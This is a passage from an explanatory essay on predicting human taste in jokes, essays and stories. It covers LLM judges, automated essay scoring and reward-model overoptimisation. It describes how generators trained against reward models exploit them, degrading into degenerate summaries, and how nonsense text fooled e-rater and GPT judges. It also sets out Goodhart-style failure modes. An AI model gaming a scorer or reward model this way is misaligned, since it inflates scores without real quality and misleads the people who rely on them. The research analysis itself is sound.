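Some of the errors may come from the descriptions that the models were given instead of the cartoons. Kazemi and colleagues used GPT-4o's descriptions from the 2024 collection, and *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* reports mistakes in 23.5% of GPT-4o's descriptions. One wrongly described a snake swallowing an animal as a turtle. But correcting the descriptions helped the trained model only a little, so these mistakes probably explain only a small part of the low scores.

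The models in this test date from early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the comparison between types of model is still interesting. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had recently made large gains in mathematics. Kazemi and colleagues note that GPT-4o scored 13.4% on a set of competition problems, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3%. On the captions, o3-mini scored 16%, seven points below GPT-4o. With 200 questions, that gap could be chance, but there is no sign that the extra reasoning helped.

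### Cards Against Humanity

In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a sentence on a prompt card with the funniest of their punchline cards, many of which are deliberately offensive. Ofer and Shahaf obtained records from the game's website of nearly 300,000 rounds in which a visitor saw one prompt and ten punchlines and picked the funniest. They trained models on about 196,000 rounds and tested them on about 49,000 others. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

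The main model picked the winning card 20.4% of the time. A version that saw only the punchlines also scored 20.4%, so including the prompt did not improve accuracy. Choosing whichever punchline had won most often in the past did slightly better, at 20.7%. A version that saw only the prompt scored 9.9%, but this result is not very informative, because all ten candidates in a round share the same prompt and the model could not tell them apart. The models had mostly learned which cards are popular. Short, crude punchlines tended to win, while long ones and obscure references tended to lose.

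The prompt does sometimes matter to people. For example, "Dying" did significantly better than usual as an answer to the question of what makes life worth living. But the cards allow about 1.2 million combinations, and more than three quarters of those that ever won did so only once, so there is little evidence for a model to learn which pairings work. The game's designers also need punchlines that fit many prompts. A modern language model might make better use of the prompt than these models from 2022, which relied on simple features of the text.

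Ofer and Shahaf then tested the model on punchlines that had not appeared in its training. Its accuracy fell to 14.6%, and its margin over chance shrank by more than half. Someone who wants to rank the existing cards could use the original model, but a writer of new cards should expect the lower accuracy. Choices also depended on how the cards were presented. The best score, 21.1%, came from a model that was given the cards' order on the screen, apparently because visitors favoured the ones in the middle.

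Each answer is also the choice of just one anonymous person, so 20% may be closer to the ceiling than it looks.

### Jokes written by language models

All these tests use jokes that people wrote. SemEval-2026 Task 1, a competition for joke-writing systems, gives some evidence on jokes that models write. The systems wrote jokes about a given headline or containing given words, in English, Spanish or Chinese, and people compared the jokes in pairs.

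Tikhonov and Ivanov came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. They had several language models generate 50 candidates for each task, removed those that broke the rules or nearly repeated others, and used their preference model to choose the best. They had hoped to adapt this model to the competition's judges but had no chance to, so they relied on preferences from visitors to their own joke-comparison site. The result is encouraging because the judges played no part in training the model. However, the competition results don't show how much the selection contributed. The generator may have been so good that a random candidate would also have won, and they could have tested this only by entering random candidates alongside the selected ones.

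Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, used language-model judges to compare nine joke-writing models on 700 prompts, 300 of them from the SemEval competition. Judging every pair of models on each prompt took 25,200 comparisons. The main judge, Llama 3.3 70B, had to choose the better joke in each pair and identify the winner's comic devices and the loser's failings. Ajayi and Mitra adopted this format after finding that simpler prompts led to problems such as too many ties and a preference for longer jokes. They also found that some judges favoured jokes by models from their own family. But Llama did not obviously favour itself, since it ranked its own jokes eighth out of nine.

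They turned the verdicts into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, using the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. On the larger set of prompts, GPT-5 came first with a rating of 1,315, and HumorGen-7B, a small model trained to write jokes, came third with 1,098. This 217-point gap means Llama should pick GPT-5's joke over HumorGen-7B's about 78% of the time.

### Why agreement between judges is not enough

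To check these rankings, Ajayi and Mitra had a second language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judge all the same pairs. They measured how similar the two rankings were with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

On both sets of prompts, the two judges agreed on the order of 34 of the 36 pairs formed by the nine models and disagreed on 2, so tau was 32/36, or 0.889. The ranking therefore changed little when one language model replaced another as judge. People might still rank the models differently, because both judges could share the same errors.

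Suppose 80% of the variation in each judge's scores comes from how polished a joke is, 10% from how funny people find it and 10% from random errors, and that polish is unrelated to funniness. The two judges' scores would correlate at 0.9, since they differ only in their random errors. Each judge's scores would correlate with the jokes' true average funniness at only 0.32, the square root of 0.1.

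Shared taste of this kind is a realistic possibility. In the Oogiri study, language models from three companies all resembled the same group of voters and differed from the voters as a whole. Rankings of whole models also tend to agree more than individual judgements do, because averaging removes random errors but not shared bias. Llama and Qwen agreed on 82.9% of individual pairs. Some of the nine models were also easy to tell apart. GPT-5 won 84% of its contests on the larger set and the weakest model won 6%, so even a mediocre judge might have ranked those two correctly.

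Better evidence comes from a separate check in which three people judged 90 pairs of jokes without knowing which models had written them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.416 among the three people and 0.432 when Ajayi and Mitra added Llama as a fourth rater. Llama therefore agreed with these people about as well as they agreed with one another, on pairs the researchers had chosen to be hard. The two language models agreed with each other more, at 0.505, as one would expect if they share some tastes that people lack. But with 90 pairs, the margin of error on any rate of agreement is about ten percentage points. The three people also judged too few pairs to rank all nine models, so how closely a human ranking would match either judge's is unknown.

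### How far the premise holds for humour

The best evidence that a model can learn a sense of humour comes from cartoon captions rated by the New Yorker contest's own crowd. A trained model picks the better caption 82% of the time when a top caption is paired with one ranked about 1,000th, but only 63% of the time when the two are closer in quality. That is accurate enough to remove most of the weak entries from a contest with 6,000 captions, which would save people a great deal of reading, but people would still need to compare the last few dozen to choose the winner.

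The premise also requires the number of ratings to be limited, and on this point the caption result is less impressive than it first appears. Its 5,580 training pairs contain thousands of captions, and according to Kazemi and colleagues each caption in the contest data has between a few dozen and a few thousand ratings. The training data therefore depend on hundreds of thousands of ratings, which the magazine's readers gave for free. A comedian or a small website would have to start with far fewer, or use a model trained on another audience's ratings. The second option is risky, since Tikhonov and Ivanov's Reddit model did little better than guessing when it predicted other audiences' preferences.

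## Predicting the quality of essays and stories

Examination boards began replacing human raters with fitted models long before anyone used such models to rate jokes. A large exam can produce hundreds of thousands of essays on a few set questions, and paying two people to read each one is expensive.

### Scoring exam essays

In the 1960s Ellis Page, an American education researcher who had once taught English, developed a program called Project Essay Grade. Page accepted that a computer could not judge style or argument directly. He called the qualities that graders care about "trins", short for intrinsic, and looked for "proxes", features that a computer could count and that tended to accompany them. The number of words might stand in for fluency, for example, and the share of uncommon words for vocabulary. The program's score was a weighted sum of these features:

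score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each *x* is a feature and each *b* is its weight. Page used regression to fit the weights to the grades that people had given a collection of school essays.

ETS, which runs the GRE exam for American graduate schools, introduced a scorer called e-rater in 1999. It has the same basic design but more elaborate features. These include the rate of grammar and punctuation errors, the number and length of segments that look like separate points, the length and rarity of the words, and how closely the vocabulary resembles that of high-scoring essays on the same question.

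Studies of such systems repeatedly found that the machine's scores agreed with a human grader's about as well as a second human's did. Let *r* again be the reliability of a single grade, which is also the correlation between two graders. A machine whose scores correlate at *q* with the essays' true averages correlates at *q*√*r* with one grader, so it matches the second human when *q* = √*r*, which is also a single human grader's correlation with the true averages. If two graders correlate at 0.7, the machine needs a correlation of 0.84 with the true averages.

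By this measure, the model is as accurate as one human grader, but it misjudges the same kinds of essay every time, while a tired grader's mistakes could affect any essay. Anyone who discovers which kinds the model overrates can therefore get an inflated score by writing one.

### High marks for nonsense

Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built a program to show this. The BABEL generator (short for Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language) takes a few keywords and produces pages of grammatical sentences with impressive vocabulary and no meaning. A sample on Perelman's web page, *BABEL Generator*, includes the claim that "knowledge is vehemently and boisterously contemporary".

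Perelman submitted nonsense essays generated by BABEL to ETS's online practice test, which used e-rater, and recorded 38 scores, 19 for each of the GRE's two essay types. Each pair of essays scored between two 4s and two 6s, where 6 is the highest mark. To make the essays longer, he generated two from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together, which brought some to 999 words. Reporters at Motherboard repeated the experiment for *Flawed algorithms are grading millions of students' essays*. Both of their nonsense essays scored 4, which is supposed to indicate a competent argument and acceptable clarity. A commentary from the NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, concluded that the software gave higher marks for length, the number of paragraphs and long, rare words, and missed some glaring grammatical mistakes.

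Testing e-rater on ordinary exam essays could not have revealed the problem. Students who are trying do not write pages of fluent gibberish, so a scorer that checks for meaning and one that ignores it may give much the same marks. Even a few exceptions would hardly change the average error. If one essay in a thousand is nonsense and receives a 6 instead of a 1, the average squared error rises by 0.025 (25 divided by 1,000), while two human graders who differ by one point on half the essays have an average squared difference of 0.5.

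A scorer can therefore agree closely with people on honest work and still give high scores to bad work written to exploit it. Measuring this vulnerability requires someone to search for bad essays that score well. Selecting essays or training a model by a predictor's score also amounts to such a search, even when nobody intends to cheat.

ETS acknowledged the problem. Michael Flor, Aoife Cahill and Martin Chodorow wrote that they expected automated systems to give BABEL essays unfairly high scores. They described the remedy as a repeated process in which developers add a defence to the scorer whenever a new trick is discovered. Their own defence was a classifier, trained on BABEL essays and good-faith ones, that flags essays resembling BABEL's. ETS received a patent for it, issued to Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2023), in *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays*.

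Perelman objected in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that a classifier trained to recognise BABEL's prose solved a problem that does not exist, because BABEL was a research tool that no student could use in an exam. He had built it to show that students could put the features e-rater rewards into any essay, however incoherent. A student who has memorised rare words and all-purpose paragraphs will not write quite like BABEL, so the classifier may miss that student's essay.

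A human reader is a more general defence. For the GRE itself, as opposed to the practice test, ETS has had a person score each essay and used e-rater as a check. If the two scores differ too much, a second person reads the essay. The first reader would probably give nonsense a low mark, so Perelman's results do not show that a BABEL essay would have earned a high mark in the real exam. But the saving is limited because a person still reads every essay. If the scores disagree on one essay in ten, the exam needs 1.1 human readings per essay, compared with 2 when two people read everything. Using e-rater alone would save more readings but leave the exam open to nonsense essays like BABEL's.

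### Predicting readers' favourite stories

Unlike exam graders, readers of fiction have no common scoring guide, so researchers usually predict which of two stories people prefer. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built *LitBench*, a large collection of such story pairs, from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to shared prompts.

The researchers tried to remove the effect of exposure on the votes. In every pair, the story with more upvotes was posted later, so a longer period of voting could not explain its lead. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and the gap between them had to be at least 25%. Winning stories were longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

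Controlling for posting time and story length mattered more than the amount of data. When Fein and colleagues trained a small model on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time, its accuracy levelled off at about 65%. With more than a million pairs that controlled for posting time but not length, it reached about 70% and strongly preferred the longer story. The same model did better when trained on a much smaller set that controlled for both.

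The best trained predictor, a Bradley–Terry model of the kind used for jokes, agreed with the voters on 78% of the test pairs. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 73%, while two small open models scored between 58% and 60%. No predictor could have reached 100%, because chance could easily decide the winner of some pairs, such as one where a story has 14 upvotes and the other has 10.

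People wrote all of these stories, so the researchers also tested the predictor on machine writing. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and showed 46 British and American crowd workers the stories that the predictor ranked best and worst for each prompt. The workers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. Claude did no better than chance on these stories.

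Fein and colleagues regard this as evidence that the predictor works on new material. It probably does to some extent, but the effect is small for a comparison between the first and last of 64 stories. For best-of-*n* selection, the relevant comparison is between the first story and a typical one. If a typical story lies halfway between the two extremes, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that readers would prefer the selected story only about 54% of the time. The 57% is not directly comparable with the 78%, though, because each worker's choice is one person's opinion, while the Reddit results combine many people's votes. The 64 stories may also have been too alike for workers to have much preference.

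### Predicting what professional writers prefer

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used the judgement of professional writers and needed far fewer examples. They assumed that when a professional edited a paragraph written by a language model, the edited version was better than the original. They trained predictors on 1,000 such pairs, along with quality scores from 1 to 10 for both versions.

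The Writing Quality Benchmark tests models on 4,729 judgements of pairs of texts, drawn from five existing collections. Experts made the judgements in four collections and a crowd made those in the fifth. The best trained predictor was right 74% of the time. Prompted models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, scored from slightly below 50% to a few points above it. They did especially badly when one text was by a person and the other by a machine, because they tended to choose the machine's. In one example, a model chose a machine-written paragraph over a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, citing the paragraph's emotional depth.

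A publisher could afford to have a thousand paragraphs edited, so this result gives more support than the cartoon captions did to the premise that a model can learn from limited ratings. But the predictor may have learned something simpler than quality. In every training pair, the worse paragraph was unedited machine prose and the better one had been edited by a person. Learning to recognise machine prose would therefore have helped the predictor in training, and also on the benchmark's comparisons between human and machine writing.

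A second test is harder to explain this way because a language model wrote all the candidates. It generated several revisions of a draft, the predictor scored them, and nine experienced writers judged the results. The writers agreed with the predictor 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when the predicted scores differed by more than one point. A user could therefore accept the predictor's choice when the scores are far apart and ask a person otherwise.

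Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to remove all the easy clues. Their WritingPreferenceBench has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, all machine-written, in genres from poetry to advertising. They screened out texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length. Eleven trained annotators graded the texts from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect. They kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

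Ying and colleagues tested ready-made reward models, most of them trained for general use, and 14 prompted language models. No one trained a predictor on these judgements. Four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7%, and the prompted models averaged 53.9%. One reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing scored 81.8% in English, so the researchers concluded that predicting taste may require explicit reasoning.

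Their own results give little support for that conclusion. In English, two other reasoning reward models scored only 57% and 63%, and o3, a prompted reasoning model, scored 48%. The three reward models may differ because of their training data or the models they were built on. In *LitBench*, training a predictor to reason before choosing lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%.

The averages also hide real differences between models. The prompted judges' accuracy in English ranged from 46% to 69%, and over 1,200 pairs, 69% is far above chance. However, some of the large swings between genres probably reflect small samples. One reward model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry, which matches two correct answers out of 11, and the other models' scores in that genre are consistent with a similar number of pairs. Two of the reward models also have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres,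 which looks like a copying error.

| Collection | Whose preferences | Test pairs | Predictor trained for the task | Prompted judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Reddit voters | 2,480 | 78% | 58–73% |
| Writing Quality Benchmark | Experts and a crowd | 4,729 | 74% | Near 50% |
| WritingPreferenceBench (English) | Trained annotators | 1,200 | None tested | 46–69% |

Training on relevant preferences helped in both cases where researchers tried it, as it did with cartoon captions. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the prompted judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may be better. Researchers still use the collections to check this. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests new reward models on LitBench and the crowd's part of the Writing Quality Benchmark, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench.

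### Heilig's literary nonsense

Accuracy on these collections measures how well a predictor agrees with human judgements of stories that nobody wrote to deceive it. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested language-model judges with a method similar to Perelman's. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, describes the tests.

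Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions of the passage, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The most extreme versions were almost meaningless. One had photons whispering prayers and an "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". He asked OpenAI's models to rate each version out of 10 for literary quality, and repeated the tests many times.

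The models consistently rated the nonsense above the plain version, even with reasoning switched on. The effect appeared in models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time. Heilig also added nonsense to arguments he asked the models to evaluate, and found that it could make their verdicts more or less favourable.

He had published a similar experiment in August 2025, and afterwards noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. If so, the change was narrower than ETS's detector, because the later models still gave high ratings to other nonsense.

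Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge who was not involved, agreed that the effect could short-circuit a model's judgement. He thought people could exploit it in processes with little human oversight, such as journals' use of language models to review submissions. But he doubted that people are so different from models. Readers have admired obscure prose before, and the original passage is so plain that a low mark for literary quality is reasonable. To test this, people could rate the same passages without knowing their origin. If they also preferred the nonsense, the models would be predicting human ratings correctly, and the ratings themselves would be flawed.

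The tests had not yet been peer reviewed and covered only one company's models. AFP did not report the ratings, so the size of the effect is unclear. Still, the pattern is similar to e-rater's. Both kinds of scorer gave high marks for unusual words, which often accompany good writing, even when the writing wasn't good.

Heilig thinks that OpenAI used other language models to judge GPT-5's prose during training, and that GPT-5 learned as a result to write what those models rate highly rather than what people find coherent. This is conjecture, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-5's literary style. A simpler possible explanation for the high ratings is that the models were trained on a lot of admired prose with dense imagery and learned to associate dense imagery with admired writing, which could happen without any machine judge in the training.

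### Whether literary quality can be predicted at all

Fein and colleagues say that open-ended stories lack a ground truth, but that people's preferences about them still converge. This is their reply to the objection that a model has nothing to predict if there is no fact about which of two stories is better. As evidence, they cite the similar reading lists of creative-writing degrees and a 1982 study in which expert writers largely agreed when ranking poetry and prose. The reading lists are weak evidence, because teachers may copy one another's lists.

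Readers don't all have to agree about quality for predictions of their judgements to be testable. Whether most voters on a particular forum preferred story A to story B is a fact, so a prediction about it can be wrong even if no story is better than another in any deeper sense. The prediction has to specify the readers. It also has to specify the setting, because beliefs about a text's author bias both human and machine judges of style (*The human-authorship halo*, 2025).

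A model can predict how people will judge a story without having the human experience that gives the story meaning. Similarly, the joke recommender predicted which jokes people would like better than their friends did, though it had never found a joke funny. Some people object that a model cannot judge fiction without human experience, and Fein and colleagues count this lack as a limitation of their predictors. It may be a good reason not to call a model a critic.

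The objection is stronger when readers of the chosen kind are evenly split, because there is no majority for a model to predict. *LitBench* and WritingPreferenceBench both leave out pairs without a clear winner. This is sensible for testing predictors, but it makes them look more accurate than they would be on two stories chosen at random.

Even a clear preference among readers may not tell a publisher or prize jury what they want to know. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), GPT-4o extracted the premises of ten stories of about 500 words by winners of a flash fiction competition, then wrote a new story from each premise without seeing the original. Readers who did not know where the stories came from recognised GPT-4o's versions as kitsch, even when they liked them better. Ten pairs is a small sample, but these readers' answers depended on what they were asked. A predictor would favour GPT-4o's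 stories if it were trained on what these readers liked, but the competition winners' stories if it were trained to avoid what they considered kitsch.

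## Why a predictor fails on content chosen to please it

Perelman was looking for essays that e-rater would overrate, but choosing items by their predicted score turns up overrated ones even when nobody is looking for them. How much this matters depends on the kind of errors the predictor makes.

### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose that predicted funniness and true funniness (a joke's true average rating) both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Measure both in standard deviations above the average. The highest predicted score among 100 jokes will then be about 2.5. For any one joke,

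expected true funniness = correlation × predicted score

so the winner's true funniness is only about 1.25 on average. That is still a good result. A joke at 1.25 is funnier than 89% of jokes, and the chance that the winner is worse than average is only about 8%. But a user who took the score at face value would have expected a joke funnier than 99% of them.

Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. Even if estimates are right on average across all options, the option with the highest estimate tends to be worse than estimated, because overestimated options are more likely to rank first.

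The curse causes disappointment but no harm, because the winner's expected true funniness still rises with more candidates, from 0.77 with 10 to 1.62 with 1,000. A user who knows the correlation can avoid the disappointment by halving every score, although the same joke still wins.

### Rare but enormous errors

If a predictor's errors follow a bell curve, very large ones almost never happen. Suppose instead that one joke in 200 contains a quirk, such as an odd string of symbols, that adds between 10 and 1,000 standard deviations to its predicted score, regardless of how funny it is. Any joke with the quirk will score higher than every joke without it. A set of ten candidates probably includes no such joke, but a set of a thousand almost certainly includes several, and the one with the largest bonus gets the highest score whether or not it is funny.

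| Candidates | Winner's true funniness, bell-curve errors only | Winner's true funniness, with the quirk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.01 |

With the quirk, the best number of candidates is about 40. With 1,000 candidates, the top-scoring joke is about as good as one picked at random, even though its score is higher than the winner's score with 40.

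Errors have a *heavy tail* if the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as *x* grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of the result in the table, assuming that errors are unrelated to quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. As the score required to keep an item rises, the average quality of the kept items returns to that of an ordinary item, because nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error. When the errors have thin tails, as in a bell curve, the average quality of the kept items continues to rise with the threshold.

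Heavy-tailed errors of this kind make selection useless, but the jokes it picks are no worse than random ones. Selection does harm when a feature raises a joke's score but lowers its quality. Suppose 20-word jokes in the rated collection are usually funnier than 10-word ones, and the predictor learns to add points for every extra word. This works well enough on ordinary jokes, but a generator trained on the score may end up writing 200-word jokes that are worse than the ones it wrote at the start. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention seeing this with chatbot answers, which became very long even where people would have preferred short ones.

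### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. It takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four kinds in 2018, which apply to predictors as follows:

- *Regressional*: the score is partly noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. The optimiser's curse is an example.
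- *Extremal*: the score tracks quality in ordinary content but not in extreme content, as with the 200-word jokes.
- *Causal*: a feature accompanies quality without causing it, as rare words do in essays.
- *Adversarial*: someone deliberately manipulates the score, as Perelman did with his nonsense essays.

The distinction matters because the four kinds have different effects. Gao and colleagues show that if the only problem were bell-curve noise unrelated to quality, true quality would always rise with the score, only more slowly. If true quality falls in an experiment while the score rises, the predictor must have a worse problem than the optimiser's curse.

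### Summaries trained too hard

The best-known experiment with human raters is OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked people to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and fitted a reward model to more than 64,000 of these comparisons. They then used reinforcement learning to train models to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

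To find out how far they could optimise a generator against the reward model, the researchers trained a series of generators against an earlier version of it. Training penalised each generator for moving away from the original, and they varied the size of the penalty so that some generators changed a little and others a great deal. People then compared the generators' summaries with those Reddit users had written for their own posts.

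Light training against the reward model produced summaries that people liked more. With heavier training, the reward model's predicted scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries less. Eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The most heavily trained generators produced text such as strings of question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

The same paper gives a simpler example with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE matched the raters' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from generators trained only to imitate people. For generators trained on human feedback, the figure fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. It fell even though nobody had trained these generators to score well on ROUGE, because their summaries had improved in ways that ROUGE doesn't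 measure.

This is strong evidence that a predictor can fail on content optimized for its scores, because people judged the results. But the experiment covers only one task and one small, early reward model, and human ratings are too expensive for anyone to repeat it with dozens of predictors.

### A large model in place of people

Gao and colleagues, who also worked at OpenAI, avoided the cost of human judges by using a model in their place. This "gold model" was a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), fitted to human comparisons, and they treated its scores as the truth. It compared pairs of answers to written instructions, and they fitted smaller predictors, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to its choices. They could then use a small predictor to select answers, or to train a model to write them, and check the results against the gold model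 as often as they liked.

To compare results they needed a measure of how far selection or training had moved the generator from where it started. They used the *KL distance* (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL = average of log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the probability that the changed generator writes text *x*, Q(x) is the probability that the original writes it, and the average runs over the texts that the changed generator writes. KL is zero if nothing has changed. If the original would write a certain joke once in 100 attempts and the new generator writes it every time, KL is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-*n* selection there is an exact formula:

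KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 3.6 for the best of 100 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

Writing *d* for the square root of KL, and setting the original generator's average true score to zero, they found that these formulas fitted the gold model's scores well:

best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

In each formula, α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly overoptimisation then reduces it. The best-of-*n* formula was chosen using results for up to 1,000 candidates. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, so it is unlikely to be just a curve that happened to fit the original data.

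According to the formulas, true quality under best-of-*n* peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that value. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 candidates. Under reinforcement learning, true quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that value.

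Larger predictors had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the predictor's size, so larger predictors helped mainly by delaying the decline. Training on more comparisons led to higher true scores and less overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, predictors of every size were barely better than guessing. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

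A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare selection with training. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal predicted scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

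### What a synthetic human leaves out

A gold model's judgements are much easier to predict than people's. The same input always produces the same output, and in this experiment the model labelled the higher-scoring text as better however small the difference. People, including the judges of the edited headlines, are far less consistent, so a predictor fitted to their ratings would need many more comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

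The small predictors also had the same design as the gold model. If both overrate the same kind of text, their shared mistake counts as real quality and the experiment underestimates the problem. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their set-up also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people actually want.

Neither difference gives much reason to think that overoptimisation is an artefact of the synthetic set-up. The summarisation experiment found the same rise and fall with human raters. The exact formulas, and any numbers calculated from them, are much less certain to apply to people.

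### Keeping the generator close to the original

If quality falls when a generator moves too far from where it started, an obvious precaution is to penalise the movement. Many systems are trained to maximise

average predicted score − λ × KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the true quality available at a given KL, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

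Kwa and colleagues proved that the KL penalty can fail completely when the predictor's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the original generator writes a nonsense text once in a million attempts, and the predictor scores it 10,000 and ordinary texts about zero. If a trained generator writes the nonsense once in 1,000 attempts, its average score rises by about 10. The KL distance is only 0.006, about a thirtieth of the distance for choosing the better of two candidates. The other 999 texts are no better than before. If the tail is heavy enough, a generator can reach any average score this way while keeping the KL distance arbitrarily close to zero.

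They then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random words and word fragments with both models, and 16,000 chatbot-written passages with the larger one. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, although one set was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense also found nothing that would let a generator get a high score while incurring only a small penalty. They could not search every possible text, so a rare and very large error might still exist.

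Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors have thin tails and are unrelated to quality, weakening the penalty should keep improving results. But in the synthetic experiments, the true score fell. They think the errors are most likely related to quality, for example because a feature that earns points also makes the text worse. Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavy tails and the public ones did not.

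A predictor can fail on content chosen for its high scores even if its errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose it is exactly right about very good and very bad jokes but makes large errors in both directions on jokes within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores will go almost entirely to middling jokes that it overrated, so selecting for even higher scores can't raise true quality past one standard deviation above average. Checking the average error at each level of quality would not reveal this problem.

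### How much more ratings help

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the number of comparisons affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. Leaving out a term for how many of the compared texts are relevant to a given request, their result is that the largest possible improvement in true quality is about

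σ × √(2 × min(K, log M))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the original generator's texts, K is the largest KL distance allowed, and M is the number of comparisons. The smaller of K and log M limits the possible improvement. Once K exceeds log M, further selection or training does not raise this limit and increases the risk of overoptimisation.

The rule holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different texts. If the comparisons are the only information about quality, the most anyone can do is find the best of those texts. When quality follows a bell curve, the expected quality of the best text rises very slowly as the number of texts grows. This argument assumes that the texts' qualities are independent, so a comparison gives no information about texts outside it. A real predictor does generalise to new texts, and Aouad and colleagues tested experimentally whether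 the rule would still hold.

Researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. They fitted predictors with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then used them to choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. The highest true quality that each predictor reached closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation, and for about 95% or 96% when they added noise that changed a third of the comparisons. For the smallest predictor, a formula using log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. It is much clearer that quality grew slowly, because formulas in which it rose with M itself or the square root of M fitted far worse.

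If the rule is right, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the possible improvement by only about 41%. Doubling the improvement possible with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. The first few thousand ratings are valuable, but collecting more is a slow way to make hard optimisation safe. Aouad and colleagues have not tested the rule with human preferences. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed generator rather than training one by reinforcement learning, which moves the content further from the original.

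### Why the most accurate predictor may not be the best to train on

Researchers usually choose between predictors by their accuracy on pairs, as in the tests on cartoon captions and Reddit stories. But *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a perfectly accurate predictor can train a generator more slowly than a very inaccurate one.

A predictor's accuracy depends only on the order in which it ranks texts, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. It makes a text more likely to the extent that the text scores higher than the generator's other attempts. If a generator writes ten jokes and the predictor scores them from 0.500 to 0.509 in exactly the right order, the differences are too small to provide much training signal.

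Researchers commonly rescale scores, but multiplying them all by 100, for example, may not solve this, because a predictor can spread its scores widely overall and still bunch them together for the texts a particular generator writes. For example, it might give gibberish a 0 and every coherent joke about 0.5. A weak generator that often writes gibberish would learn quickly from these scores, but one that already writes coherent jokes would learn almost nothing. The best predictor to train on therefore depends on the generator.

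Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the variance of the scores that a predictor gives to the generator's own texts. They proved that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

1 / (variance)^(1/3)

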